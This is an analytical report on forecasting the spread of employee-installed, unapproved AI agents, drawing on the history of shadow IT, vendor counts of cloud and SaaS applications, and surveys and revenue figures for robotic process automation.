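# Forecasting the spread of unsanctioned AI agents from the history of shadow IT

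## What counts as an unsanctioned AI agent, and what would a forecast predict?

Shadow IT is technology that people use at work without the approval of their organisation's IT department. Employees have done this for about as long as offices have had computers, using home-made spreadsheets, cloud services that a manager put on a credit card, and more recently chatbots. Some now do it with AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to decide what to do on a computer and then do it. Agents are too new for there to be a long record of how they spread without approval, but several of the older technologies have one, mostly from vendors and analysts. Those records are the obvious place to start a forecast, though how useful they are depends partly on what exactly is being counted.

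### Shadow IT, shadow AI and agents

Silic and Back (2014), in *Shadow IT*, define shadow IT as any hardware, software or other solution that employees use inside an organisation and that has "not received any formal IT department approval". An everyday example is a sales team that keeps its customer list in a free online database without approval. This counts as shadow IT even if the database is excellent and the team means well.

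Shadow AI is the part of shadow IT in which the unapproved tool is an AI system. It includes both a personnel officer pasting a draft warning letter into a private chatbot account and a programmer running an unapproved agent, though these are very different uses of AI in a company. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with senior staff at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organisations, held between December 2025 and April 2026. Interviewees at 26 of the organisations described shadow AI as common, but the researchers found no evidence of unapproved agents at any of the 27. A figure for shadow AI therefore can't be used as a figure for unapproved agents.

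*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) defines an agent as a program that connects to a language model, runs a loop that turns the model's output into actions, and has tools that carry those actions out. If someone tells an agent to chase unpaid invoices, the program passes the request to the model, which replies with an action, such as opening the ledger. A tool opens the ledger, and the program passes the contents back to the model, which picks the next action. This repeats until the reminders have gone out. The loop separates an agent from a chatbot, which would draft a reminder and leave the rest to a person. The definition covers both commercial coding assistants and home-made scripts of a few dozen lines.

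### Forty years of going round the IT department

The habit predates the personal computer. In the 1970s, some staff at large firms began writing their own programs on the company's central computer, which they used from terminals under an arrangement called timesharing. For *The Management of End User Computing*, Rockart and Flannery (1981) interviewed about thirty such users at a multi-billion-dollar manufacturer they called APEX. Over five years, the firm's data processing budget had grown by 10% a year, while use of the timesharing system had grown by almost 25% a year. By the end, the system had more than 3,000 users and accounted for a quarter of the firm's spending on running computers. Part of the appeal was avoiding the wait for the official systems group, which one programmer estimated would take at least eight months to begin development on a request.

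Spreadsheets and small databases on personal computers brought the same kind of work to the individual desk in the 1980s. BankAmerica's data processing budget had no line for personal computers, so from late 1981 employees bought them and claimed them as office supplies. When companies later installed single, firm-wide systems for finance and stock, some staff built private systems beside them, which researchers named "feral". Kerr and Houghton (2007), in *Power Relationships that Lead to the Development of Feral Systems*, traced the ones they studied to distrust of the new system, ineffective training and difficulty getting data out of it, and traced these problems to struggles between operational and financial managers. Cloud applications then removed the need to build or install anything. With agents, staff are again building their own tools, though a few sentences of instruction may now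 be enough.

*Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT* (Klotz, Kopper and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 107 scholarly works for the reasons people use shadow IT. Poor alignment between the IT department and the rest of the business came up in 41% of the works, as did shortcomings in the official systems. The slowness of the IT department came up in 21%. These percentages show how many publications mentioned a reason, not how many employees were moved by it. The review recommends closing the gaps in official systems, but it also cites one study in which users of shadow systems rated the mandatory system just as useful as non-users did. If that holds more widely, giving every employee an approved agent would reduce unapproved ones by less than IT departments hope.

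### Unsanctioned is not the same as ungoverned

The programs at APEX are harder to classify, because they ran on a system that the company provided and paid for. Yet one undocumented model, maintained by a single employee, supplied the sales targets that determined salesmen's bonuses. Approving the system gave management very little information about how people were using it.

The same gap exists for agents, so two terms are needed. An agent is *unsanctioned* if nobody with authority over the organisation's technology has approved it. It is *ungoverned* if it has no known owner, no entry in an inventory, or no limit on what it can access.

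If a developer installs a coding agent on a work laptop and tells no one, the agent is unsanctioned. It is also ungoverned, because it appears on no list and can open anything the developer can. This case most resembles classic shadow IT.

An agent that an accountant builds inside the company's approved office suite is harder to classify. The accountant types some instructions, gives the agent access to the shared finance folder and starts using it without any review. The agent is unsanctioned if each agent needs its own approval. But an IT department that licensed the suite and left the agent-building feature switched on might say it had approved whatever staff made there. The agent is ungoverned on either view, because nobody has decided what it should be allowed to read or send. Any published count of unsanctioned agents should state whether it includes agents like this one, because they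 could easily outnumber all the others.

Some agents were approved but have owners who have since left the firm, which makes them sanctioned but ungoverned. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) uses "ownerless" for agents whose creators have left the organisation. Administrators can review, block or delete these agents, and can give a shared agent a new owner if it was made in Agent Builder or Copilot Studio, two of Microsoft's tools for making agents. Because ordinary staff turnover produces ownerless agents, the number of ungoverned agents in a firm, unlike the number of unsanctioned ones, can rise in a month when nobody builds or installs anything.

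### Three numbers that a forecast could be about

"Unsanctioned agents will double next year" could refer to at least three quantities: the share of organisations that have at least one such agent, the share of employees who use one, or the stock, meaning the number of agents that exist at a given moment.

In a hypothetical firm of 1,000 people, one analyst installs an unapproved agent in January. The firm would now answer yes to a survey asking whether it has any unsanctioned agents. If every firm surveyed were like this one, the survey would correctly find that 100% of companies have them, even though 99.9% of employees had never used one. Twelve months later, 20 employees use unapproved agents. Eighteen run one each, and the other two are developers who each run 91, one per project, so the total stock is 200 agents.

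Over the year, the share of organisations with unsanctioned agents has not changed, but the number of employees using them has grown twentyfold and the number of agents two-hundredfold. The firm can accurately describe its position as 100%, 2% or 200 agents, depending on which of these it measures.

The stock of agents can also be smaller than the number of users. If 600 of a firm's 1,000 employees share one agent, the stock is one and the employee share is 60%. Something like this happened with timesharing, where Rockart and Flannery estimated that 70% to 80% of users did no programming and worked with systems that others had written. It would be a mistake to convert between users and agents with a fixed ratio, particularly one taken from an older technology. Which number matters depends on the decision. A firm planning staff training needs the employee share, whereas a security team that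 has to find, review and shut down agents one at a time needs the stock.

### The S-curve and the doubling time

The share of people who use a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. Growth is slow at first because few people have the tool or have seen it work. It speeds up as users show the tool to others, then slows once most people who want it have it. The share finally levels off at what is called the saturation level, which may be well below 100%. Forecasters use several equations for this curve, which differ in how growth begins and where the curve bends.

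Rockart and Flannery described something similar inside companies, using Gibson and Nolan's 1974 theory that a technology goes through stages of initiation, "contagion", control and integration. In firms at the initiation stage, employees outside the data processing department used up to about 10% of the company's computing capacity. In firms at the contagion stage they used 20% to 40%, and a manager at Xerox expected the share there to reach 75% by the end of the 1980s. Earlier in the history of company computing, managers had ended contagion by cutting projects and imposing standards, often harshly. A curve can therefore flatten because of a crackdown rather than because everybody has what they want, and in that case growth may resume when the crackdown ends.

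During the steep part it is convenient to express growth as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double at its current rate. Two measurements are enough to work it out:

doubling time = elapsed time × ln 2 / ln(growth factor)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and the growth factor is the later value divided by the earlier one. Timesharing at APEX grew by a factor of about 1.25 in a year, which gives a doubling time of 0.693 / 0.223 = 3.1 years. The data processing budget grew by a factor of 1.10, which gives 7.3 years. In the imaginary firm, the number of employees who use agents doubles every 2.8 months and the stock doubles every 1.6 months. The share of organisations has no doubling time because it did not grow.

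The formula is easy to misuse because it assumes steady percentage growth, which an S-curve has only near its beginning. A share of 40% cannot double twice, since it would exceed 100%. The stock has no such limit, because one person can run any number of agents. Small early figures also have large relative errors. If two surveys a year apart put the employee share at 2% and then 4%, the implied doubling time is twelve months. But if each survey could be off by one percentage point, the true share might have stayed at 3%, or it might have risen from 1% to 5%, doubling about every five months.

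### Why every count is partial

Underreporting is a bigger worry than sampling error. People who use unapproved tools have reasons to keep quiet, and many don't know they have anything to report. One study that Klotz and colleagues cite found that 80% of employees who broke IT standards were unaware of it. Panko and Port (2013), in *End User Computing*, compared the systems that employees build for themselves to dark matter, because they exist in enormous quantity and are largely invisible to IT departments and researchers.

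Klotz and colleagues report that organisations look for shadow IT by monitoring networks, scanning computers for installed software, surveying employees, examining help-desk requests and auditing existing systems. Each method works for some tools but not others, and most are poorly suited to finding agents. A home-made agent has no installer, so an inventory of installed products will not include it, and its traffic to a model can look like any other encrypted connection. Even a purpose-built detector can miss an agent that runs only intermittently. When Canale and Soulis tested theirs on one, about one scan in three caught it. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues doubted that logs, surveys or incident reports alone could capture shadow AI, so they interviewed senior staff, who could describe only what they had noticed.

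Klotz and colleagues define shadow IT as covert, so a tool becomes "business-managed IT", a separate category, once the IT department identifies it. Kooper, Furstenau and colleagues (2018), in *Shadow IT and Business-Managed IT*, call this a conceptual dilemma for the field. It is a worse problem for a forecaster, because finding tools would by itself lower the count of shadow IT. Silic and Back's test avoids this by still counting tools that the IT department has found but not approved, and the same rule is the sensible one for agents.

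Most of the 107 scholarly works in the review did not set out to measure how much shadow IT there is or how fast it grows. Sixty-three used qualitative designs, chiefly case studies and interviews, and only 22 gathered data by survey. The review sorts the literature into 34 themes under causes, outcomes and governance, and none of them is the speed at which shadow IT spreads.

Canale and Soulis nevertheless credit the review with concluding that chief information officers vastly underestimate the extent of shadow IT. The review makes this remark only in its introduction, citing a trade article. A 2015 TechCentral.ie piece with the same title as that article, *CIOs vastly underestimate extent of shadow IT*, relies on data from the network equipment company Cisco. Cisco's *Shadow IT* reports that the typical firm uses over 730 cloud services, while its chief information officer would guess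 51. The review's introduction also cites another trade article for the figure that 80% of employees use unapproved software. These claims may still be true, and the first is quite plausible, but the evidence on scale comes from companies that sell network products, even when a scholarly paper is cited for it.

A partial count may still be good enough to estimate growth rates. If an organisation detects a third of its agents every year, its totals will be far too low, but its doubling time will be right. If it detects a third one year and two thirds the next, however, it will record a doubling even if the number of agents has not changed.

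## How fast did unapproved cloud and SaaS applications spread?

Most of what we know about the growth of shadow IT comes from companies that sold tools for finding it. From 2013, Skyhigh Networks, Netskope and Cisco each published the average number of cloud services (software or storage run on another company's computers and reached over the internet) that their corporate customers used. In Skyhigh's and Netskope's counts, the average doubled in about two years up to late 2015, then grew much more slowly. But the counts include approved services as well as unapproved ones, and at least one analyst thought Cisco's were exaggerated. Later counts of software subscriptions are far lower, and they fell for a year or two after 2022.

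### How a network log becomes a count

When someone at work opens a web page or an app, the company's firewall or web gateway logs the address the computer contacts. A vendor compares these logs with a catalogue of known cloud services and counts how many of them appear. *Cisco Reports a Rapid Rise in Unauthorized Cloud Use* (Low, 2016), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article by Don Clark, describes Cisco's tool working this way. Netskope's customers send their traffic through its own system, and Netskope counts the distinct apps in use at each organisation every month. It then averages the counts across organisations of similar size (Netskope, 2021).

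The number of users does not affect the count. A Skyhigh marketing director told Enterprise Times that 50 people using Dropbox would count as one service, and so presumably would one person who tried it once. The figures therefore count distinct products, which is not quite the same as the stock, because a firm can have many instances of one product. Netskope's *Cloud Report* (2019) found that the average firm used 99 separate instances of Gmail, which count as one product in the headline figure. Some of these instances were personal, and others belonged to departments or business partners.

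A vendor can count a service in a firm's logs only if the service is in its catalogue, so adding entries can raise the average even when employees change nothing. In 2019 Netskope generally classed something as a cloud service if it served many customers from one system, required a login, and could store and process data. More than 36,000 services qualified, including Facebook and YouTube, while its catalogue in 2014 had nearly 3,000. Skyhigh's catalogue grew too, from more than 16,000 services in late 2015 to over 25,000 in 2018, while its average count per firm rose by 68%. The published figures don't show whether employees used more services because more existed or the catalogue was adding services they already used.

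### Three series and their doubling times

The table shows the three vendors' main published figures. McAfee bought Skyhigh in 2018 and continued Skyhigh's series in the *Cloud Adoption and Risk Report 2019*. Cisco's first two figures each cover half a year.

| Period | Skyhigh | Netskope | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2013 | 545 | – | – |
| Q4 2013 | 626 | 397 | – |
| Q1 2014 | 759 | 461 | – |
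| Q2 2014 | 738 | 508 | – |
| Q3 2014 | – | 579 | – |
| Q4 2014 | 897 | – | 575 |
| First half of 2015 | – | 730 | 730 |
| Q3 2015 | 1,154 | 755 | – |
| Q4 2015 | 1,187 | 917 | 1,220 |
| Late 2016 | 1,427 | 1,031 | – |
| 2017 | 1,682 | 1,022 | – |
| 2018 | 1,935 | 1,246 | – |
| Early 2019 | – | 1,295 | – |

In Skyhigh's data, the average number of cloud services per company rose from 545 to 1,154 in two years, a doubling time of 22 months (24 × ln 2 / ln(1,154/545)). Netskope's average rose from 397 to 755 in about 21 months, a doubling time of 23 months. The two firms were rivals with their own customers and catalogues, so the similar growth rates are reassuring, although Skyhigh's average in autumn 2015 was about 50% higher than Netskope's.

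Cisco's average appears to have grown twice as fast, from 575 to 1,220 in about a year, an increase of 112% and a doubling time of 11 months. But Cisco gives the same data collection dates, January 2014 to July 2015, for both the 1,220 figure and the 730 figure. If both sets of dates are right, the difference of two thirds must come from a change in Cisco's customers or method, not from the passage of time. The dates in one announcement could also be wrong. Either way, 11 months is a weak estimate and should carry less weight than the other two.

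The Wall Street Journal article gives the figure as 1,120, not 1,220. It also says that use had risen by nearly 70% in roughly six months. A rise of that size from 730 gives about 1,220, so 1,120 is probably a misprint.

After 2015, growth slowed in both of the longer series. Netskope's app count had been doubling every 17 months between late 2013 and early 2015. It rose from 755 in autumn 2015 to 1,295 in early 2019, which gives a doubling time of about four and a half years. The doubling time is almost seven years if measured from the last quarter of 2015, when Netskope reported 917 apps, 21% more than in its previous report.

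McAfee's year-end figures show the slowdown more clearly. Annual growth fell from 43% in 2014 to 32%, 20%, 18% and then 15% in 2018, so the doubling time rose from just under two years to about five. The growth was close to linear, with the average firm adding 271, 290, 240, 255 and 253 services in those five years.

At the end of 2015, it wasn't obvious that cloud use would grow roughly linearly. Coles (2015), in *Eleven Essential Findings from Skyhigh’s Q4 2015 Cloud Report*, described it as growing "exponentially", based on a 38.9% rise in a year. An exponential forecast made then with a 22-month doubling time would have given about 3,700 services per firm by the end of 2018. Extending the straight line from 2013 to 2015 would have given about 2,030. The actual figure was 1,935.

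The Netskope series is usable only up to early 2019. Netskope reported an average of over 2,400 services for August to December 2019, 85% more than a few months before. By December 2020, its largest customers, those with more than 4,000 users, averaged only 1,265. A change in how Netskope counted services is a much more likely explanation than a sudden boom and collapse.

Netskope's count rose by 20% in 2020, when the pandemic sent office staff home, which it described as faster than usual. How fast an app appeared to spread that year also depended on whether organisations or users were counted. The share of organisations using Microsoft Teams rose only from 69% to 70%, while the share of users on it rose from 12% to 21%. The chat service Discord spread from 21% of organisations to 48%.

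### The false plateau of 2014

Skyhigh's average had been growing by 18% a quarter, fast enough to double in about a year, before it slipped from 759 to 738. In *Has Cloud Adoption Plateaued?*, published in July 2014, Skyhigh's director of product marketing suggested that IT departments were steering staff towards safer services, that companies were consolidating overlapping ones, and that employees had become more careful (Cook, 2014). Cook warned that one figure couldn't show whether the drop was an anomaly or a trend. Two quarters later the average was 897.

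Netskope's count had similar dips. It fell from 730 to 715 in 2015, then rose to 755 and 917. In 2017 it fell for two quarters in a row, from 1,071 to 1,053 and then 1,022, before rising to 1,181 in the next figure in the series. Digitalisation World's *Data suggests enterprise standardisation in cloud adoption* reports Netskope's reasonable guess, made before that rise, that firms might be standardising on certain services and coaching staff away from unapproved ones.

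Each quarterly fall was about 2% or 3%, which is smaller than ordinary noise. At Netskope's medium-sized customers, the monthly average began 2020 at 535 apps, peaked at 733 in October and ended the year at 644. It fell in four separate months, even though it grew by a fifth over the year. Netskope attributes these swings mainly to one-off use, such as an employee who visits a website once to edit a PDF.

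A quarter or two of decline is therefore poor evidence of saturation in data like these. The annual growth rate in McAfee's data fell steadily for four years, which is better evidence that the curve was bending. But the average firm was still adding about 250 services a year in 2018, and neither of the longer series had levelled off.

### What IT departments thought they had

The vendors also often compared the number of services they found with the number IT staff had guessed. The undercount ratio is the number found divided by the number guessed.

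| When | Who measured | Guess | Found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2013 | Netskope | about 40 | 397 | 10 |
| Mid-2014 | Netskope | 50 | 508 | 10 |
| First half of 2015 | Cisco | 51 | 730 | 14 |
| Mid-2015 | Skyhigh (financial firms) | about 60 | over 1,000 | 17 |
| End of 2015 | Cisco | 91 | 1,220 | 13 |
| 2018 | McAfee | 31 | 1,935 | 62 |

The ratio stayed between 10 and 17 until the end of 2015, then appears to have risen sharply. Much of that increase probably comes from a change in who was guessing. Netskope asked customers and prospective customers whose networks it was assessing, and Skyhigh surveyed its customers before they used its product. McAfee compared a guess of 31, from a separate survey of 1,400 IT professionals in 11 countries, with the average for its own customers, which may well have been larger companies than the respondents' employers.

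IT departments' guesses ranged from about 31 to 91 with no trend over five years, while the measured counts roughly tripled. The ratio of count to guess therefore changed mostly because the count did, and multiplying an IT department's guess by 14 would not reliably give the true figure. People also quoted the ratio loosely at the time. eWeek's *Cisco Helps Businesses Deal With Shadow IT* says Cisco found about 25 times more services than IT departments estimated, but Cisco's count of 1,220 is about 13 times the guess of 91. Dividing by the guess of 51 that Cisco reported earlier gives 24, which may be where the claim came from.

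Part of the gap also comes from disagreement about what counts as a cloud service. *The Cloud Perception-Reality Gap Lives On in CSA Survey* (Narayanaswamy, 2014) reports that 54% of 165 IT and security practitioners thought their organisation had ten cloud apps or fewer. They can hardly have been counting every website with a login. David Levin, then head of information security at Western Union, said in *Financial firms gravely underestimate cloud usage, report says* (Hackett, 2015) that people don't understand the definition of a cloud service. Levin counted essentially any service that the company didn't already provide, and the vendors also counted social media. A chief information officer who answers "51" may be counting the systems the company pays for, and could be roughly right about those.

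Unapproved applications are not always unknown to IT. Hackett also tells a story from Rajiv Gupta, Skyhigh's chief executive, about explaining cloud risks to the security chief of a large bank. The chief interrupted to say that the notes of their meeting were going into Evernote, which the bank had not approved.

### How far to trust the network counts

The published averages include approved apps, although people often quote them as counts of shadow IT. Data Centre Solutions' *Cloud application usage continues to grow* (2015) states that Netskope's figure of 730 covers "both sanctioned and unsanctioned" apps. Estimates of the unapproved share vary widely, although Netskope's own were similar, at 95% in late 2015 and 97% in 2020. In 2020, Netskope defined shadow IT as any app that a central IT or security team didn't manage.

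Andras Cser, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the Wall Street Journal that only about 30% to 40% of cloud applications were in use without approval. Cser thought Cisco's numbers seemed exaggerated and probably reflected mainly large American companies. For a firm with 1,000 cloud services, Cser's estimate implies 300 to 400 unapproved ones and Netskope's implies 950. Both estimates could be reasonable if Cser was thinking of business software and Netskope counted everything it could identify from its catalogue.

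The catalogues included some odd services. CityMD, a New York urgent care company, formally supported 15 to 20 cloud services, but Cisco's tool found about 520. These included Groupon and several advertising and brand-tracking services, which web pages often load automatically. In McAfee's data for 2018, 30% of the services were consumer ones such as Facebook and Pinterest.

Excluding consumer services makes little difference to the growth rate. McAfee's count of business services rose from 457 in 2013 to 854 in 2015, a doubling time of 27 months, compared with 26 months for the full count over the same period. An overcount or undercount has little effect on the doubling time as long as its proportion stays steady.

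Changes in the sample are more worrying, because they can distort growth as well. A security vendor's customers are firms worried enough about cloud use to pay for monitoring, and many are large, so they are not a random sample of companies. Larger organisations also use far more apps. In December 2020, Netskope's averages ranged from 258 apps at organisations with fewer than 500 users to 1,265 at those with more than 4,000.

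The vendors' customer bases also changed over this period. Skyhigh's sample covered 350 enterprises at the end of 2014 (Shah, 2015, *The Dark Side of the Web*), and the company had more than 600 customers two years later (Skyhigh Networks, 2016). New customers with more staff or more relaxed rules would raise the average even if no existing customer added a service. Netskope's industry figures hint at a similar change in its customers. Technology firms averaged 1,157 apps each in 2015, the most of any industry (Narayanaswamy, 2015, *Fall 2015 Netskope Cloud Report*), but only 772 in 2017, well below the overall average. It seems unlikely that technology firms dropped a third of their cloud apps in two years while other companies were adding them.

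The vendors also had a commercial interest in these figures, because large, alarming numbers help sell monitoring services. Clark's article describes Cisco's announcement as part of the promotion of a new service of this kind, which cost roughly $1 to $2 per employee per month. There is no sign that the vendors made the figures up, and they published some that weakened their sales pitch, including Skyhigh's dip in 2014 and McAfee's statement that growth had "slowed down significantly". The incentive probably had more effect on what they chose to count, since none of them had much reason to leave out services such as Groupon.

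### Subscriptions peaked, fell and partly recovered

A separate group of companies counts software as a service (SaaS), applications that firms rent by subscription and use over the internet. BetterCloud surveys IT and security staff, Zylo uses spending and licence records, and Productiv combines expense claims, network monitoring and sign-on records. All three sell software for managing subscriptions, so they have their own commercial interests.

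| Source | Before the fall | Low point | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterCloud | 130 (2022) | about 107 (2024) | 118 (2026) |
| Productiv | 374 (2022) | 342 (2023) | 342 (2023) |
| Zylo | 291 (2022) | 269 (2023) | 305 (2026 edition) |

Growth before the peak was fast. In BetterCloud's *State of SaaS 2026* (2026), the number of applications per organisation rises from eight in 2015 to 130 seven years later, doubling every 21 months. That is almost the same rate as in the network counts from 2013 to 2015, though from a much lower base. The average number of applications at Productiv's customers grew by 32% between 2021 and 2023, according to Help Net Security's *53% of SaaS licenses remain unused*.

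The number of SaaS applications per company then began to fall. BetterCloud's *The Number of SaaS Applications at Companies Declined For the First Time* reports a 14% drop in 2023, and CIO Influence puts the total decline from 2022 to 2024 at 18%. Productiv's *2024 SaaS Trends* (2024) places the peak at the beginning of 2023, while Zylo's averages began falling in 2022. This turning point is better supported than the one in 2014, because three companies found it using different methods and BetterCloud's decline lasted two years. However, the decline came from finance departments cutting costs rather than from saturation.

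Sources disagree on whether growth has resumed since then. BetterCloud's *The 2026 State of SaaS report* (2026) shows the average number of applications rising 11% in a year and attributes the rise to AI, with 27 AI-powered applications at the typical organisation. Zylo's *The 2026 SaaS Management Index* (2026) shows the average almost unchanged, down 0.07%. However, Zylo's previous edition gave an average of 275, which would imply growth of 11% between the two editions, so the company must have changed its sample or recalculated the earlier year.

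A flat count can also hide high turnover. Zylo (2026) found that large enterprises add an average of 21 applications a month. If such a firm's total stays level, it adds about 250 applications a year and drops as many. Anyone who has to review each new application still has about 250 a year to review.

Sign-on records show no such peak and fall. Okta sells software that lets employees sign in to many applications through one account, and it counts the applications each customer has connected. Digitalisation World's *200+ apps power the business* gives Okta's average as 88, up from 83 a year earlier. Growth then stalled for a few years before the average reached 93 in Okta's *Businesses at Work 2024* (2024) and 101 for 2024 in Okta's *Businesses at Work Infographic* (2025). These are mostly applications the company has accepted, since somebody has to connect each one to the sign-on system.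 Their number could keep growing while firms cancelled subscriptions that never went through the system.

Published figures for the share of applications outside IT's control depend on what is measured. *How big is your tech stack, really?* (chiefmartec, 2023) summarises Zylo's 2023 data, in which IT departments paid for 18% of applications, accounting for 31% of spending. Other departments and individual employees paid for the remaining 82% of applications. Some of those may have been approved, because a marketing department, for example, can buy software with IT's agreement.

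Productiv classes an application as shadow IT if nobody manages it centrally and it appears in expenses, network monitoring or Google sign-ons. CFO Dive reports that the share of applications meeting this definition fell from 53% in 2022 to 48% in 2023. In BetterCloud's 2026 survey, 56% of applications had IT approval and 44% did not. The true unapproved share is probably higher, because the respondents were IT and security staff, who can't easily count applications they haven't been told about.

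### Why the two kinds of count are so far apart

In 2015 Okta's customers had a median of between 11 and 16 cloud applications, according to Compare the Cloud's *It’s Business Time*. Cisco found 730 and then 1,220 that same year. Okta's customers may have been smaller, and medians are usually lower than averages in data like these, but neither comes close to explaining the difference.

The counts differ mainly because each source has different criteria for including a tool. Suppose an employee converts one document on a free website. The visit is recorded in the network log, so a count based on network logs may include the site. Zylo's spending records don't include it because nobody paid for it, and Okta's data doesn't because nobody connected it to Okta. An IT manager who has never heard of the site won't report it in BetterCloud's survey.

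Netskope (2022) reports that companies with 500 to 2,000 users had contact with an average of 1,558 cloud apps a month, but staff created, uploaded, shared or stored data in only 138 of them. The second number is much closer to the subscription counts and is arguably the better measure for a firm that worries about its data.

Torii's *The SaaS Benchmark Annual Report 2026* (2026) falls between the two kinds of count. Torii, which also sells subscription-management software, counts applications found through browser activity and direct sign-ups as well as purchases, and finds an average of 831 per organisation. It argues that most benchmarks are too low because they count only applications that went through procurement. Of the 831, 61.3% are shadow IT and only 15.5%, or about 129, have formal approval, which is not far from BetterCloud's 118 or Okta's 101. Another 17.1% are blocked by the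 organisation, so 831 is a generous count of the applications in use.

The subscription counts therefore miss many of the free tools that employees adopt without asking, which are the ones most like classic shadow IT. When firms cut their subscriptions in 2023, employees could keep using the free tools, and some may have switched to them after losing a paid one.

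## How fast did robotic process automation spread, and how far did it scale?

Robotic process automation (RPA) is the closest older precedent for AI agents because its software robots work through a task by themselves, whereas a cloud application does little until somebody opens it. Firms were quick to try it. In surveys by the consulting firm Deloitte, 73% of organisations were using RPA or similar tools by 2020, up from 45% in 2016. But only 13% had more than 50 automations, and growth seems to have stalled soon afterwards. Most of these robots belonged to official projects, so they are a better guide to how fast such programs can multiply than to how fast they spread without approval.

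### How a software robot works

Suppose a firm receives invoices in one program and keeps its accounts in another. The robot logs in to the first program, opens an invoice and copies the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount. It then switches to the accounting program, pastes each value into the matching box and clicks "Save". It might also follow a rule to leave any invoice over $10,000 for a person. These abilities (logging in, copying and pasting, filling in forms, following if/then rules) appear in Deloitte's *The robots are ready. Are you?*, a report on its 2017 survey.

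Commercial RPA tools replay recorded clicks and keystrokes or follow a script, and they rely on surface cues such as window titles and screen regions, according to *UFO2* (2025), a paper on desktop agents. They can process an invoice without interpreting its contents, whereas an AI agent would read the invoice and choose each step itself.

Robots and agents pose a similar problem for a security team, because both need a login and can do whatever that login allows. An employee starts and watches an "attended" robot, while an unattended one runs alone. Deloitte describes a retail bank where about 150 robots, mostly unattended, did the work of at least 400 people. A competitor that had planned less carefully needed around 500 robots for the same work. The number of robots is therefore a poor measure of how much work a firm has automated, and the same is probably true of agents.

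### Six surveys of adoption

Deloitte ran the longest series of surveys on RPA. Its percentages are probably higher than those for companies in general, because Deloitte also sells automation services and its respondents were executives who chose to answer a survey on the subject.

| Survey | Respondents | What Deloitte counted | Started | Over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 143 | RPA robots | 45% | 0% |
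| 2017 | 424 | RPA robots | 53% | 3% |
| 2018 | 530 | RPA robots | 67% | 4% |
| 2019 | 523 | Any automation | 58% | 8% |
| 2020 | 441 | Any automation | 73% | 13% |
| 2021–22 | 479 | Any automation | about 71% | about 8% |

The 2017 survey used a loose definition of "started". The 53% of respondents in that group included firms that had only investigated RPA or built a trial with one to five robots, and these firms made up 30% of all respondents. Deloitte's *Robotic roll-outs reap results* (2018) gives a figure of 67% for the next year, which has the same weakness. Only 27% of respondents had six to 50 robots and 4% had more, which leaves about 36% at the trial stage. The rise from 45% to 53% could also be due to chance, since a sample of 143 has a margin of error of about eight points.

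The apparent fall in 2019 coincides with a change of wording. Deloitte's *Number of organisations scaling automation doubles in 2019* (2019) gives the share that had "deployed any automation", including machine learning and language processing. That covers more technologies than RPA, but "deployed" is a stricter test than having begun. Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence* (2020) gives the 2019 share as 48%, not 58%. This is probably a misprint, because the later charts for firms that were automating include 302 of the 523 respondents in 2019, or 58%.

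The last row of the table is partly calculated. The 2021–22 edition of Deloitte's *Automation with intelligence* bases its charts on the 341 respondents (71% of the sample) whose firms were automating. It also reports that the number of organisations working at scale had doubled since 2018, which implies about 8%, down from 13% in 2020. This fall may not be real, because the share of respondents from the Americas rose from 21% to 47% between the two surveys. The share of all respondents with more than ten automations only fell from 36% to 34%, so a plateau is more likely than a decline.

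RPA alone reached fewer firms than the later rows suggest. In 2020, 78% of the firms that were automating had implemented RPA, or about 57% of the whole sample. In 2021–22, the share of the whole sample was about 53%.

In 2017, Deloitte made two predictions from the same data. It predicted 72% adoption by 2020 by adding the firms that planned to adopt RPA within two years to those that already had. This was close to the 73% it later found under a broader definition. It also predicted that RPA would be nearly universal within five years if adoption continued at its current level. Almost five years later, nearly three in ten respondents had not automated anything.

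### Revenue kept growing for longer

The research firm Gartner estimates worldwide sales of RPA software. The early figures come from Gartner (2019, 2020, 2022), and those for 2022 and 2023 come from Gartner's *Market Share Analysis* (2024). Process Excellence Network's *Gartner releases Magic Quadrant for robotic process automation (RPA)* quotes the 2024 figure, and Laiye, an RPA vendor, quotes the 2025 figure.

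| Year | Revenue | Growth in the year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $519m | – | – |
| 2018 | $846m | 63% | 17 months |
| 2019 | $1,411m | 63% | 17 months |
| 2021 | $2,389m | 31% | 31 months |
| 2022 | $2.6bn | about 22% | 42 months |
| 2023 | $3.2bn | 22% | 42 months |
| 2024 | $3.8bn | 18% | 50 months |
| 2025 | $3.9bn | 9% | 8 years |

The growth rates are Gartner's own and safer to use than the dollar amounts, which don't form a consistent series. Growth of 9.1% to $3.9 billion in 2025 implies about $3.6 billion in 2024, not $3.8 billion, so Gartner probably revised its 2024 figure. The 2021 figure measures customer spending, which may differ slightly from vendor revenue.

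Revenue also understates growth in the number of robots if prices are falling. The 2021 figures imply that revenue grew by about 29% in 2020, and Gartner expected average prices to fall by 10% to 15% that year. If they did, the amount of software sold rose by 43% to 52%. Gartner expected most new spending to come from large organisations adding capacity, which would raise revenue without changing the share of firms that had adopted the software.

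A single product can grow far faster than its market. UiPath's revenue rose more than sevenfold in 2018, from $15.7 million to $114.8 million, while the whole RPA market grew by 63%. A forecast based on UiPath's customers alone would have greatly overestimated RPA's growth, and a forecast based on one popular AI agent could make the same mistake.

Gartner's (2018) long-range forecast was quite good, even though its estimate for 2018 itself was about 20% too low. In November 2018, Gartner predicted spending of $2.4 billion in 2022, and the actual figure was $2.6 billion. The forecast implied average growth of 37% a year, well below the 57% that Gartner thought the market was achieving at the time. Extending the 63% growth of 2019 would have given a forecast of about $26 billion for 2025, nearly seven times the actual figure.

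Competition from AI contributed to the recent slowdown but not to the earlier one. Gartner analyst Arthur Villa, quoted by Process Excellence Network, wrote that AI had introduced alternatives to traditional RPA. Some firms may have stopped buying robots because they were buying agents.

### The assimilation gap

Firms often start using a technology without scaling it. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation*, Fichman and Kemerer (1999) plotted two curves for each of three software technologies, one for the firms that had acquired it and one for the firms that had deployed it. They called the widening distance between the curves an assimilation gap. The gap was moderate for relational databases and fourth-generation programming languages, and very pronounced for computer-aided software engineering tools, which help developers design and write programs. They warned against concluding from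 sales data that a technology is bound to become widely used.

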